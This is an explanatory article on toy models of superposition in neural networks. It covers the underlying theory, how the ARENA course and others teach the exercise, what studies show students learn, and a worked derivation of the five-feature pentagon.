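# Toy models of superposition as a first exercise in interpretability

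## The small network students train, and the idea it illustrates

A toy model of superposition is a small neural network that researchers train on artificial data to study how a network can store more pieces of information than it has dimensions. The best-known version squeezes a list of numbers, most of them zero, into a shorter list and then tries to rebuild the original. Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, introduced it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to break trained networks into parts people can understand, now train this network as a first exercise.

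### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The model grew out of a puzzle about neurons. A neuron is one of the numbers that a layer of a network computes, and its activation is the value of that number on a given input. Networks would be easier to interpret if each neuron stood for one thing. Elhage and colleagues describe an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red, another only for a left-facing curve, and another only for a dog's snout. Some real neurons come close, such as the curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Many others respond to several things with no evident connection, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Neurons that stand for one thing seem to be rare in large language models. Brains have something similar to polysemantic neurons. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a mathematical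 theory of superposition* that the neuron famous for responding to pictures of Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

Polysemantic neurons make a network harder to interpret because a high activation could have any of several causes. If every neuron had one meaning, a researcher could list what the network represents by going through its neurons one at a time.

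The superposition hypothesis is one explanation, and it depends on the idea of a *feature*, a property of the input that a network represents. This definition is loose, and Elhage and colleagues had little success tightening it. Counting any function of the input would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", while counting only properties that people understand would exclude any that a protein-folding network may have discovered but no chemist has named. They provisionally settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. The toy model avoids this difficulty because each feature is one entry x_i of the input vector.

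The activations of a layer with m neurons form a point in an m-dimensional space. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, each feature i has a direction W_i in that space, and the layer's activations are a sum x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + … of the directions of the active features, each scaled by its feature's value. The familiar evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

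*Superposition* means representing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that overlap. Only m directions can be exactly perpendicular in m dimensions, but for any fixed small overlap, the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with m. The overlap causes *interference*: a readout along W_i also picks up a false signal from every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to it. Two other quantities determine whether the benefit of representing more features outweighs this interference. The *sparsity* S is the probability that a feature is zero on a given input, and features that are rarely active rarely interfere with each other. The *importance* I_i is the weight that training gives to errors on feature i.

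### Polysemanticity without superposition

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, though the two are easily confused. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes the first neuron compute (x_1 − x_2)/√2 and the second compute (x_1 + x_2)/√2. Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the two features still occupy two perpendicular directions, so there is no superposition, and rotating the directions back recovers x_1 and x_2 exactly.

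Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this example to argue that a definition of superposition should mention directions and leave neurons out. They adopt the one that Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) proposed in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. A set of features is in superposition if two conditions hold:

- every feature in the set has a direction that overlaps with that of some other feature in the set, so that W_i · W_j ≠ 0;
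- a single decoder can read all of them back from the hidden layer, leaving at most a small fraction ε of each feature's variance unexplained.

The rotated code fails the first condition. A heap of overlapping directions from which nobody can recover anything fails the second. (The definition does not itself require more features than dimensions. When there are more, and all of them have directions, some overlap is unavoidable.)

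Superposition guarantees polysemantic neurons, because if a layer of m neurons stores more than m features, at least two of them must share a neuron. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Rotation is one cause, and Shi and colleagues describe another, taken from work by Lecomte and colleagues. In networks with ample room for every feature, random starting weights can place several features near the same neuron, and a penalty that encourages sparse activations can then keep them there.

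Explanations of superposition sometimes blur this distinction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that on the superposition view, polysemantic neurons result from a mismatch between the axes that the architecture fixes and the directions that training finds. The rotated code has this mismatch too, so the mismatch can't distinguish it from superposition. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) is more careful and treats superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons.

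The older term "distributed representation" is similarly ambiguous. Suppose a layer must represent sixteen pictures, each showing one of four shapes in one of four colours. With sixteen neurons, each picture can have its own neuron. Eight neurons are enough if four stand for shapes and four for colours. Four are enough if each picture gets its own binary pattern, since 2⁴ = 16. Both shorter codes are "distributed", but their features differ. The eight-neuron code has one neuron for each of its eight features, the four shapes and four colours. In the four-neuron code, each picture is a feature, so four neurons represent sixteen features. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, therefore splits the old term into two ideas, composition and superposition.

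A layer has a *privileged basis* if something in the architecture makes its individual axes special, usually an activation function that acts on each axis separately. Word embeddings don't have one. If every embedding is multiplied by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights undo the multiplication, the network behaves exactly as before, although every axis now means something different. The hidden layer of the basic toy model also lacks a privileged basis, because rotating it does not change the output. The basic exercise therefore demonstrates superposition, but its hidden units are not neurons in the sense relevant to the original puzzle of polysemantic neurons. To get neurons, Elhage and colleagues had to build a second model with an activation function on the hidden layer.

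### The network and its training

Each input is a vector x of n numbers, one per feature. Each x_i is independently zero with probability S and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In most of the experiments, S is the same for all features. With n = 20 and S = 0.9, an input has two active features on average. The vector represents the activations of an imaginary larger network, large enough to give every feature its own neuron. A single entry might correspond to "this word refers to a particular famous person".

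The network has two steps. An encoder W, a matrix with m rows and n columns, compresses the input into m numbers, and a decoder tries to undo the compression:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the others alone. Column i of W is the direction W_i along which the encoder writes feature i. Training adjusts W and the bias b to reduce the squared error, weighted by importance and summed over inputs and features:

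L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

One of the standard runs has n = 20 features, m = 5 hidden dimensions and importances I_i = 0.7^i, so the last feature is about a thousandth as important as the first.

Everything that happens later follows from the formula for a single output, which Prieto and colleagues write as a signal plus interference:

x'_i = ReLU( ‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i )

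The first term is the feature itself, scaled by the squared length of its direction. The sum is what leaks in from the others.

A colour example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrates this. The features are the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, stored in a plane along three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. For pure red, (1, 0, 0), with zero bias, the decoder computes 1 for red and −1/2 for each of the others. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and the output is exactly right. But the encoder maps a medium salmon, (1, 2/3, 2/3), to the same point as a dark red, (1/3, 0, 0), so no decoder could recover both. This network outputs the dark red for either input.

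If at most two of the three colours may be present, every point in the plane again has a unique source, and in principle a decoder can recover it. This decoder, however, turns full red plus full green, (1, 1, 0), into (1/2, 1/2, 0), which has the right two colours at half strength. So sparsity removes outright collisions, and it also means that a single layer with a ReLU rarely gets the amounts wrong.

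Elhage and colleagues use the same W to read features as to write them, mostly for practical reasons. With a separate decoding matrix, each feature would have one direction for writing and another for reading, and it would be unclear which one "the direction of feature i" meant. Reusing W works in practice, and it also has some mathematical justification, since the transpose of a matrix with perpendicular unit columns undoes it, and the columns here are at least close to perpendicular.

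Sharing the matrix reduces accuracy. Shi and colleagues show that for a purely linear decoder, independent features of equal variance and evenly spread unit directions, decoding with W itself gives n/m times the error of the best freely chosen matrix, or 1.5 times for the three colours. But sharing the matrix does not seem to cause the overlaps. Ivanitskiy and colleagues report that in a version with separate matrices, the product of the two has much the same pattern, with equal entries on the diagonal and small ones everywhere else.

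The bias also has two uses. If the network gives a feature no direction, its best output for that feature is the average value, (1 − S)/2, which the bias supplies. When S = 0.9, this is 0.05. For features in superposition, a negative bias is useful because it filters out interference. Suppose that, before the bias is added, the output is 1 for an active feature and 0.1 for an idle one because of interference. A bias of −0.1 turns these into 0.9 and 0, and slightly longer columns in W bring the 0.9 back up to 1. But the bias also removes genuine activations below the threshold, so a large negative bias loses real signal.

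### Why the linear control drops features

To find out what the ReLU contributes, students also train a control without it, x' = WᵀWx + b, on the same data with the same loss. However sparse the features are, the control represents the m most important ones in mutually perpendicular directions and does not represent the rest. In the run with n = 20 and m = 5, WᵀW has five ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

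This resembles principal component analysis, the standard method for compressing data linearly, which keeps the m directions along which the data vary most. Elhage and colleagues wanted a more mechanical explanation, and adapted one from earlier work by Saxe and colleagues on networks without activation functions. Up to a constant factor the loss is

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)²

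*Toy Models of Superposition* calls what the first sum measures *feature benefit*. This sum shrinks as more features get directions of full length. The second sum measures interference, and it is zero only if all the directions are perpendicular. When n is larger than m, there is a tradeoff between reducing the first sum and reducing the second.

For example, with three equally important features in two dimensions, dropping one and storing the other two at right angles gives a loss of 1, all of it from the missing feature. Storing all three at full length and 120 degrees apart makes the first sum zero, but six interference terms of 1/4 each add up to 1.5. Shortening the three directions until their squared length is 2/3 brings the total down to 1, the same loss as dropping a feature. Sharing dimensions can match the loss from dropping features but never go below it. When the features differ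 in importance, dropping the least important ones is best. The control has in effect m units of representation to distribute, with at most one per feature, and the loss is lowest when they go to the m most important features. Changing the sparsity makes no difference because, once the bias has accounted for the averages, it multiplies every term by the same factor.

With the ReLU restored, the overlaps of −1/2 still make the other two outputs negative when one feature is active, but ReLU sets them to zero. The interference that added 1.5 to the loss in the linear network adds nothing here, while dropping a feature still adds about 1. Interference increases the loss only when several features are active together, which seldom happens if features are sparse enough. This asymmetry between interference and dropping a feature explains most of what students see on the screen, including the pentagon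 that five sparse features can form in two dimensions.

The rule that a linear network gains nothing from superposition depends on the features being independent. If they are correlated, the principal components are mixtures of features. Prieto and colleagues show that a linear network can sometimes recover more features than it has dimensions in this case, and that the overlaps help the reconstruction.

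### Older roots

Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that little of this was new in 2022. Mathematicians working on compressed sensing had long studied when a sparse vector can be recovered after being compressed into fewer numbers. They recover it by solving an optimisation problem for each input, which is far more powerful than one layer with a ReLU. Sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field applied to natural images in the 1990s, describes data as sums of a few elements from a large dictionary. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point to earlier work on words with several senses, in which the vector for "tie" is approximately a sum of "discourse atoms". The main atoms lie close to words about clothing and words about competition records.

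### What the designer puts in by hand

In the toy model, training determines which features get directions, how long those directions are, and how they lie relative to one another. It also determines the sparsity at which a feature goes from dropped to stored, which the phase diagram charts. The designer sets everything else the model displays before training.

Students start with a list of all n features and can look up the direction of each. Nobody has such a list for a language model. The toy model is worth studying in large part because students can check an interpretation against the true features, but this also means they never have to work out what the features are.

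The features are independent and usually equally sparse, unlike in real text, where "December" and "Christmas" often appear together. Elhage and colleagues ran some experiments with correlated features, but the basic exercise doesn't include correlations. They also acknowledge that distributing feature values uniformly between 0 and 1 is an arbitrary choice.

The hidden layer is a sum of feature directions because the designer chose a linear encoder, h = Wx. The toy model therefore assumes the linear representation hypothesis and shows what follows from it, so it cannot be evidence for the hypothesis. Finding out whether language models store their features as fixed directions requires studying the language models themselves.

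Finally, the toy's loss rewards the network for reconstructing the features themselves, whereas a language model is trained to predict text and represents a feature only to the extent that it helps with prediction. The importances are a hand-chosen stand-in for this usefulness. Shi and colleagues also point out that a later layer may make good use of a feature even if nobody can reconstruct its value to a given accuracy, and the toy's loss doesn't account for this.

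Elhage and colleagues give reasons for their assumptions about the data. They argue that most positions in an image contain no dog's head and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King, so real features are plausibly sparse. They also argue that language models have information about so many minor public figures that these alone presumably outnumber the neurons. These arguments are reasonable, but nobody in 2022 could measure the sparsity or importance of the features in a real model, and the paper lists both among its open questions.

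*Toy Models of Superposition* shows that superposition happens in at least some neural networks, but says it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced core results before publication, so the doubt is about whether the findings extend to larger networks. The paper's guess is that superposition, and the coexistence of clean and polysemantic neurons, will probably carry over, but that the geometric shapes and the way they form during training are much less certain to.

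## How courses use the exercise, and what is known about what students learn

The most developed teaching version of the toy model comes from ARENA, a programme in London that trains people for technical work in AI safety. Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, wrote most of the exercises. In *How ARENA course material gets made*, he describes starting from Anthropic's code notebook. His earliest versions were little more than that notebook with a few lines removed for students to fill in, and later versions moved further from it.

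### The parts of the ARENA set

In the first part, students build the basic network. They write the function that computes x' from x, the function that draws batches of sparse inputs, and the importance-weighted loss. They then train several copies side by side at different sparsities. With two hidden dimensions, they can plot the feature directions as arrows, and with five features the arrows spread into a pentagon as the features become sparser.

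The second part changes only the data, so that some features tend to appear together and others never do. McDougall's reason is that most features in real models are anticorrelated, because an image or a passage of text contains only a few of the things it could. That limit has only a small effect by itself, however. If each input activates exactly k of n features, chosen at random, the correlation between any two features is −1/(n − 1), or about −0.001 for a thousand features. Stronger anticorrelations require features that exclude each other.

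In the third part, students add an activation function to the hidden layer, which gives it a privileged basis. McDougall presents the first two parts as a model of the residual stream, the running total of vectors that a transformer's layers add to. He presents the third as a model of the MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that do much of a transformer's computation. Students also train a network to compute something from features in superposition, whereas the earlier networks only had to store them.

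The fourth part, on feature geometry, uses more hidden dimensions than a plot can show. Students write code to calculate feature dimensionality D_i, the fraction of a hidden dimension dedicated to feature i. Anthropic's notebook did this calculation inside a plotting function, but McDougall made it a separate exercise because he thought the concept was worth understanding.

In the fifth part, students train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the toy model's hidden layer. An SAE is a wider network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions. Some of its units stop responding during training, so students write a routine that restarts them. By the end, the SAE recovers all five features.

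A bonus part covers double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again. In a later paper, Anthropic researchers explored the idea that this happens when a network stops storing individual training examples in superposition and starts storing features. The earlier parts divide the work into small functions, but in this one students replicate the paper in a single open-ended exercise, with a lot of guidance.

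McDougall explains in *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)* that students check their own answers. They fill in functions in one notebook, run tests on them, and turn to a second notebook of solutions when they are stuck. He often writes a hint for a step where he got stuck himself, and he tries to end each part with a plot or some other satisfying result. The tests check only the code, so a student could pass all of them without being able to explain why the plot shows five arrows and not two. A student who opens the solutions notebook early can also read its explanations of the plots before trying to work them out.

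### Shorter versions

McDougall's first release had seven exercise sets. He called the first three the core and described feature geometry and double descent as interesting but less essential. The release ended with an SAE trained on a language model. In October 2024 he expanded the material and split it in two. Set 1.3.1 kept the theory, while the much larger 1.3.2 was mostly about SAEs in real language models and began with a streamlined toy-model section. He recommended 1.3.2 to most people, and said that anyone eager to get to real models could probably skip even the streamlined section.

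To make that section, McDougall kept only the parts on plain superposition and on SAEs. Someone who mainly wants to use SAEs hardly needs the parts on feature geometry and double descent, but McDougall also left out correlated features and the privileged basis, which matter more. Students who did only the short version saw only independent features. They also never saw the toy model produce a polysemantic neuron, because it has no true neurons without a privileged basis.

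ARENA has since renumbered its interpretability chapter. In *New ARENA material*, 1.3.1 is a set on linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. The toy-model set now appears to be 1.5.4, according to an anonymous study guide, arena-in-12-weeks' *Superposition & toy models*. The guide also reports that ARENA currently advises students who are short of time to do the toy-model and SAE parts and look briefly at the privileged basis. If the guide is right, ARENA has restored some of what the 2024 short version left out. Another page of the guide, *Small models*, assigns the set alongside 1.5.1, on a network that classifies brackets as balanced or unbalanced, and 1.5.2, on a network that learns modular arithmetic. ARENA therefore seems to group the toy-model set with other small networks that researchers can study in full, and no longer with SAEs in language models.

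ARENA moved its material to a new website in 2026 and left the previous pages online without updating them, so older links still lead to the old numbering. The superposition set is optional for people who attend the course in person. In its call for applicants, ARENA lists superposition among the topics participants can choose from after finishing the core exercises.

### Posters, demonstrations and seminars

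Some courses use the toy model without a guided notebook. For a Cambridge master's course in 2022–23, students made a poster on the paper by Elhage and colleagues, replicating the linear and ReLU models at densities from p = 1 down to p = 0.001. They report that the most important features keep their own dimensions at first, while less important ones share dimensions in antipodal pairs, with two features stored in opposite directions. At the highest sparsities, every feature is in superposition and negative biases appear. Making a poster requires students to put their conclusions into words, which ARENA's test functions don't require.

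A browser demonstration, *Toy Model of Superposition*, requires no code at all. Users set n, m, the density and how quickly importance declines from one feature to the next, choose a linear or ReLU output, and press a button to train the network. Three presets, all with n = 20 and m = 5, cover the central comparison:

- a linear network with very sparse features (p = 0.001);
- a ReLU network with dense features (p = 1);
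- a ReLU network with very sparse features (p = 0.001).

Only the third shows superposition. Comparing it with the first isolates the effect of the ReLU, and comparing it with the second isolates the effect of sparsity. A user can learn this in a few minutes but doesn't see how the data and the loss produce superposition.

Lectures sometimes introduce the toy model after an example from language models. The Stanford slides *Linear Representation* (2026) begin with how a network might store the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. One unit in effect detects "Michael", another detects "Jordan", and the network adds "plays basketball" to its running total when both are present. The slides then consider a network with too few units to detect everything it needs to, and introduce superposition, interference and the toy model in response.

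Other university courses move to real models almost immediately. Carcassi's *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models*, at the University of Amsterdam, spends the first week on lectures and student presentations of papers. From the second week, groups do projects using existing software for SAEs, activation patching and finding circuits. Fithian's Berkeley syllabus, *AI Interpretability*, plans four weeks on what interpretability is for, then nine on what researchers can do with real models.

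### Why the toy model suits a class

McDougall looks for exercise sets that cover an active area of research, teach a mixture of theory and coding, and don't need excessive computing power. The toy model meets the last criterion especially well, since students can train it in a browser.

The exercise has known answers, because outside researchers replicated the core results and one of them, Tom McGrath of DeepMind, solved the smallest case exactly. So a student whose plot looks quite different from the published one has good reason to suspect a bug.

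Beginners who start with a language model have no such check. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) found this in a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students, which they describe in *PatchLens*. The students used the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate states into words, on a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters. Nine of the ten who completed the tutorial found signs of interesting behaviour in their own prompts, but they struggled to design experiments that would show whether a finding was general. Lincroft and colleagues add that a researcher learns something when an intervention changes nothing, but a beginner can't tell whether the prompt was badly chosen or the tool is broken.

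A student using the toy model can change the sparsity, retrain, and compare every feature direction before and after. This makes it easier to learn how to run an experiment. But the student gets little practice with results that nobody can check, which are the norm in research on language models.

### What ARENA's surveys measure

There is no known published test of what students learn from the toy-model exercise. ARENA surveys its participants before and after the course, but it reports results for interpretability as a whole rather than for this exercise.

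In the January–February 2026 course, the average rating that 29 participants gave their own competence in mechanistic interpretability rose from 3.7 to 7.0 out of 10. In the May–June course, ARENA reports a rise from 3.7 to 6.4 for 26 participants (6.3 elsewhere in the same report). The participants probably did know more after a week of intensive work, but we can't tell from the ratings how much anyone learned from the toy model, or even how many participants tried it. Superposition was one of eleven topics that ARENA lists for that week, and some participants in the second course said that they and others had reached only about halfway through the intended material. There was also no comparison group.

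ARENA calls self-assessment an imperfect measure, and it asked both groups to judge in hindsight how accurate their first ratings had been. In the first course, roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. In the second, most thought their ratings had been broadly accurate. This check is sensible, but it also relies on self-assessment.

In a comment under McDougall's original post, a reader noted that the SAE exercises give every feature the same importance, and asked how importance would work in a real model. The reader had skimmed the Anthropic paper and seen how it used importance, but not where the numbers came from. McDougall replied that in a language model, a feature's importance would be the average amount by which it reduces the prediction loss. This is only one comment, but it shows that someone can follow the code without knowing what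 one of its main quantities represents.

### A controlled study of a related tool

Lincroft and colleagues ran a controlled study of teaching with interpretability tools, but it did not include the toy model. They built PatchLens, which lets beginners use the logit lens and activation patching (copying an internal state from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes). They compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, an interactive visualisation of how GPT-2 works.

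Lincroft and colleagues recruited people online who had no formal background in AI and randomly assigned them to PatchLens or Transformer Explainer. After exclusions, 32 people remained in the PatchLens group and 29 in the Transformer Explainer group. The study took each person about an hour and ended with a survey that asked everyone the same thirteen multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text. The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the Transformer Explainer group 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for this difference of 1.22 questions runs from 2.78 in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens, and the study could reliably detect only a difference of 2.20 or more. They therefore call the comparison inconclusive. It makes a large advantage for PatchLens unlikely, but it doesn't establish that Transformer Explainer taught more.

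The study also can't show that either group learned anything, because nobody took the test beforehand. One question depended on the word "weights", which Transformer Explainer uses and the PatchLens tutorial doesn't, and that question accounts for about a quarter of the difference in scores.

The groups differed much more clearly in what they did. Twenty-one of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. PatchLens users also reported slightly lower mental demand, with a median of 7 out of 10 against 8. They experimented far more but did not go on to show more knowledge. Students could likewise enjoy watching a toy model's features form a pentagon without learning more from it.

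The results also matter for interpreting ARENA's surveys. PatchLens users rated their own understanding higher than Transformer Explainer users did (3.45 versus 3.30 out of 5), but they answered fewer questions correctly (57% versus 67%). Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, but self-ratings were a poor guide to which group had scored better.

### What a study of the exercise would have to measure

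Measuring what students learn from the exercise would require a test before and after it, and a comparison group that spends the same time on something else, such as reading the paper or using the browser demonstration. The questions should ask for predictions that students can't copy from a plot they have already seen.

The arena-in-12-weeks guide contains good material for one such question. It gives three feature directions in two dimensions, with overlaps of 0.3, 0.33 and −0.8, and a code comment describes the overlaps as interference between features. A test could ask which overlap causes the largest error in a ReLU output model with zero bias when only one feature is active. The correct answer is 0.33, because a negative overlap pushes the inactive feature's output below zero, where the ReLU removes it. Students who understand what the ReLU contributes should get this right, but those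 who have learned only that overlap means interference will probably choose −0.8.

A second question could be whether two perpendicular features rotated by 45 degrees are in superposition. They are not, but students who rely on the guide's explanation may well answer yes. The guide says neurons are polysemantic because they are not "the true conceptual basis", and this is equally true of the neurons in the rotated case.

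The test should also cover what the toy model implies about language models, because teaching materials differ from the original paper on this point. In *Toy Models*, a chapter of an online course, Tsugrii (2025) introduces the model by claiming that its insights "transfer remarkably well". Elhage and colleagues were far more cautious, especially about the geometric shapes. A student could explain the pentagon perfectly and still wrongly expect to find pentagons throughout a language model.

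A single ARENA cohort would be too small for such a study. If its 26 participants were split into two equal groups and their scores varied as much as those in the PatchLens study, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 3.4 questions or more out of 13. A pre-test would make smaller differences detectable by accounting for what each student already knew, and pooling several cohorts would help further. A second test some months later would show whether the understanding lasts, which Lincroft and colleagues did not measure either.

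## Five features in two dimensions

The first exercise uses a network small enough to draw, with n = 5 features and m = 2 hidden dimensions. W has ten entries and b has five, so training adjusts only 15 numbers. The student plots each column of W as an arrow, and an arrow of almost zero length means the network does not represent that feature.

### What appears as sparsity rises

*Toy Models of Superposition* opens with three plots of this network at rising sparsity S, for five features that differ in importance. At S = 0, the two most important features have arrows at right angles and the other three have none. At S = 0.8, the four most important features form two antipodal pairs that make a cross, and the fifth still has no arrow. At S = 0.9, all five features have arrows, which form a pentagon.

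The cross works without any bias. If one feature of a pair is active at value x, its partner's output before the ReLU is −x, which the ReLU turns into zero. The other pair is perpendicular, so its outputs are also zero. The network therefore reproduces any one of the four features exactly when it is active alone, at any strength. It makes mistakes only when both features of a pair are active. It then outputs the difference between their values for the stronger feature and zero for the weaker one.

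A plane can hold at most four arrows with no positive overlaps. Five arrows divide the circle into five angles, at least one of which is 72 degrees or less, so at least two features overlap positively. The ReLU doesn't remove positive false signals, so the pentagon is the first arrangement in two dimensions that needs a negative bias.

### The pentagon by hand

We number the features 1 to 5 around the circle and give every arrow the same length r and every output the same bias b. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap of r² cos 72° = 0.309r². Other pairs are 144 degrees apart and have an overlap of −0.809r².

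Now switch on feature 1 at value 1. Before the ReLU, the outputs are:

- r² + b for feature 1;
- 0.309r² + b for its neighbours, features 2 and 5;
- −0.809r² + b for features 3 and 4.

The first should be 1 and the rest should be zero or less. Features 3 and 4 are below zero because both terms are negative. For the neighbours, the bias has to cancel the leak, so 0.309r² + b = 0. Subtracting this from r² + b = 1 gives 0.691r² = 1, so r² = 1.447 and b = −0.447. With these values, the network outputs exactly 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the others, and by symmetry the same holds for each feature.

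The arrows are longer than 1 to make up for what the bias takes off the active feature. Elhage and colleagues give a formula for this length, ‖W_i‖ = 1/(1 − b_i), but it doesn't fit this pentagon. With b = −0.447 it gives 0.69, an arrow shorter than 1. The condition r² + b = 1 gives r = √(1 − b), which is 1.203. (They sometimes write the bias with a minus sign in front of it. Reversing the sign of b in their formula gives 1.81, which is also wrong.)

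The correction is exact only at value 1. For a single feature at value x, the output is ReLU(1.447x − 0.447), so a feature at 0.5 comes out as 0.276, and anything below 0.309 comes out as zero. This happens because the bias subtracts the same amount whatever the value, while the longer arrow adds an amount proportional to it.

Since the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, training settles on a compromise. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) calculates the best pentagon for very sparse features, where almost every non-empty input has exactly one active feature. Its arrows are slightly shorter and its bias is weaker than in the pentagon worked out by hand. The table compares the two. The loss is the total squared error over the five outputs, averaged over inputs with one active feature.

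| | Exact at value 1 | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow length r | 1.203 | 1.170 |
| Bias b | −0.447 | −0.282 |
| Output for a feature at 1 | 1 | 1.088 |
| Output for a feature at 0.5 | 0.276 | 0.403 |
| False output of each neighbour, feature at 1 | 0 | 0.141 |
| Loss | 0.0318 | 0.0158 |

The trained pentagon allows some interference but reproduces weak values more accurately, and this trade-off halves the loss compared with the hand-worked pentagon. Arrows of length 1.17 are therefore not a sign of a bug in a student's code. If the features were always either 0 or 1, the hand-worked pentagon would reconstruct any single active feature perfectly.

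By the same measure, the best regular pentagon with zero bias has a loss of 0.053. The cross has a loss of 0.067, all of it from the missing fifth feature. So a pentagon without a bias is only a little better than dropping a feature, and most of the pentagon's advantage over the cross comes from the negative bias.

### Two features at once

The analysis so far assumes that one feature is active at a time. The next step is to switch on two features at full strength and see how the hand-worked pentagon reconstructs them.

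| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (72° apart) | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (144° apart) | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two neighbours reinforce each other. The network identifies both correctly and overstates them by 45%.

Features 1 and 3 are both active and nearly cancel each other. Each one's value before the ReLU is 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, so both outputs are zero. Feature 2 lies between them and is inactive, but it receives 0.447 from each, and the bias removes only one of these contributions, leaving an output of 0.447. The network therefore misses both active features and gives a positive output for an inactive one. Its squared error is 2.2, compared with 2 for a network that always outputs zeros.

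A better decoder would not help, because the encoder makes this input indistinguishable from another one, as happened with the salmon and the dark red in the colour example. The sum of arrows 1 and 3 points along arrow 2 and is 0.618 times as long, so this input has the same hidden point as feature 2 alone at value 0.618. The trained pentagon has the same fault with a larger false reading, about 0.56. If all five features are active at full strength, the five arrows sum to zero, and the network gives the same output as for an empty input.

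Half of the ten possible pairs are neighbours and half are 144 degrees apart. The pentagon is therefore useful only if inputs rarely activate two or more features at once. At S = 0 nearly every input activates all five features, and the pentagon would be a terrible code. With five independent features at S = 0.8, about 39% of the non-empty inputs contain two or more active features. This falls to 20% at S = 0.9 and 10% at S = 0.95. The arrows overlap just as much in every case, but the damaging combinations become less common as S rises.

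The exercise supports well the intuition that features can share space if they are rarely active together. The student can derive this on paper and then see training produce the same arrangement. However, the intuition is about average loss. Sparsity makes the false reading of feature 2 rare but doesn't reduce its size when it happens.

### Making one feature more common or rarer

The regular pentagon depends on the five features being alike. Elhage and colleagues started with five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, and then changed how often one of them was active. The other four arrows moved away from that feature's arrow when it became more common and closer when it became rarer. This happens because interference with a common feature causes errors more often, so the arrangement with the lowest loss leaves more room around it.

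The pentagon stretches in this way only until the odd feature becomes rare enough. Then that feature's arrow drops to zero length, and the other four abruptly form two antipodal pairs. Elhage and colleagues plotted the loss of each arrangement and found that the two curves cross. The stretched pentagon still exists beyond that point, but the two pairs have a lower loss.

The losses that Chen and colleagues calculated allow a rough estimate of where this happens when all the features are very sparse. An unstretched pentagon costs 0.0158 each time any feature is active. The cross costs nothing for four of the features and an average of 1/3 when the fifth is active. If the fifth feature is ρ times as common as each of the others, the cross is better when

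ρ/3 < 0.0158 × (4 + ρ)

which holds when ρ is below about 0.2. The real pentagon can stretch to reduce its loss, so in this limit the fifth feature would have to be somewhat less than a fifth as common as the others before the network dropped it.

This experiment is a useful addition to the basic exercise because it separates two effects of sparsity. The network tends to store more features when all of them become rarer, but when only one becomes rarer, the network tends to drop that feature, since storing it brings less benefit while its arrow still picks up interference from the rest.

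### Why one run is not enough

A student who trains the network once may get a cross, although the lowest-loss arrangement is a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues warn that gradient descent is much harder with two hidden dimensions than with three. They got clean results only by training each model several times and keeping the run with the lowest loss. *Demonstrating Superposition* rebuilds the opening figure in plain C as a learning exercise, and its video ended up showing the model settling on a suboptimal arrangement.

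The likely reason is that two arrows in a plane can't change places unless they point in the same direction at some moment or one of them first shrinks to zero, and either would raise the loss. In three dimensions, one arrow can go around the other.

Chen and colleagues studied this process with six features in two dimensions. They showed that regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where the slope is zero, so training slows down near them. The loss curve stays flat for a while, then drops suddenly as the arrows rearrange, for instance from a cross to a pentagon. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs close to a cross, and fewer than ten moved to another arrangement.

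A single plot therefore can't separate the effect of sparsity from bad luck in training. Students can tell the two apart by running each setting several times and comparing the losses as well as the plots. In the sparse limit with equal importances, the cross has about four times the loss of the pentagon, so the difference is easy to see.

### Is the pentagon the natural shape?

The pentagon, the best-known picture from the paper, appears here because there are five features and two dimensions. Students could easily conclude that superposition tends to produce pentagons, but three equally important sparse features form a triangle and four form a cross. Both of these arrangements reproduce any single feature perfectly.

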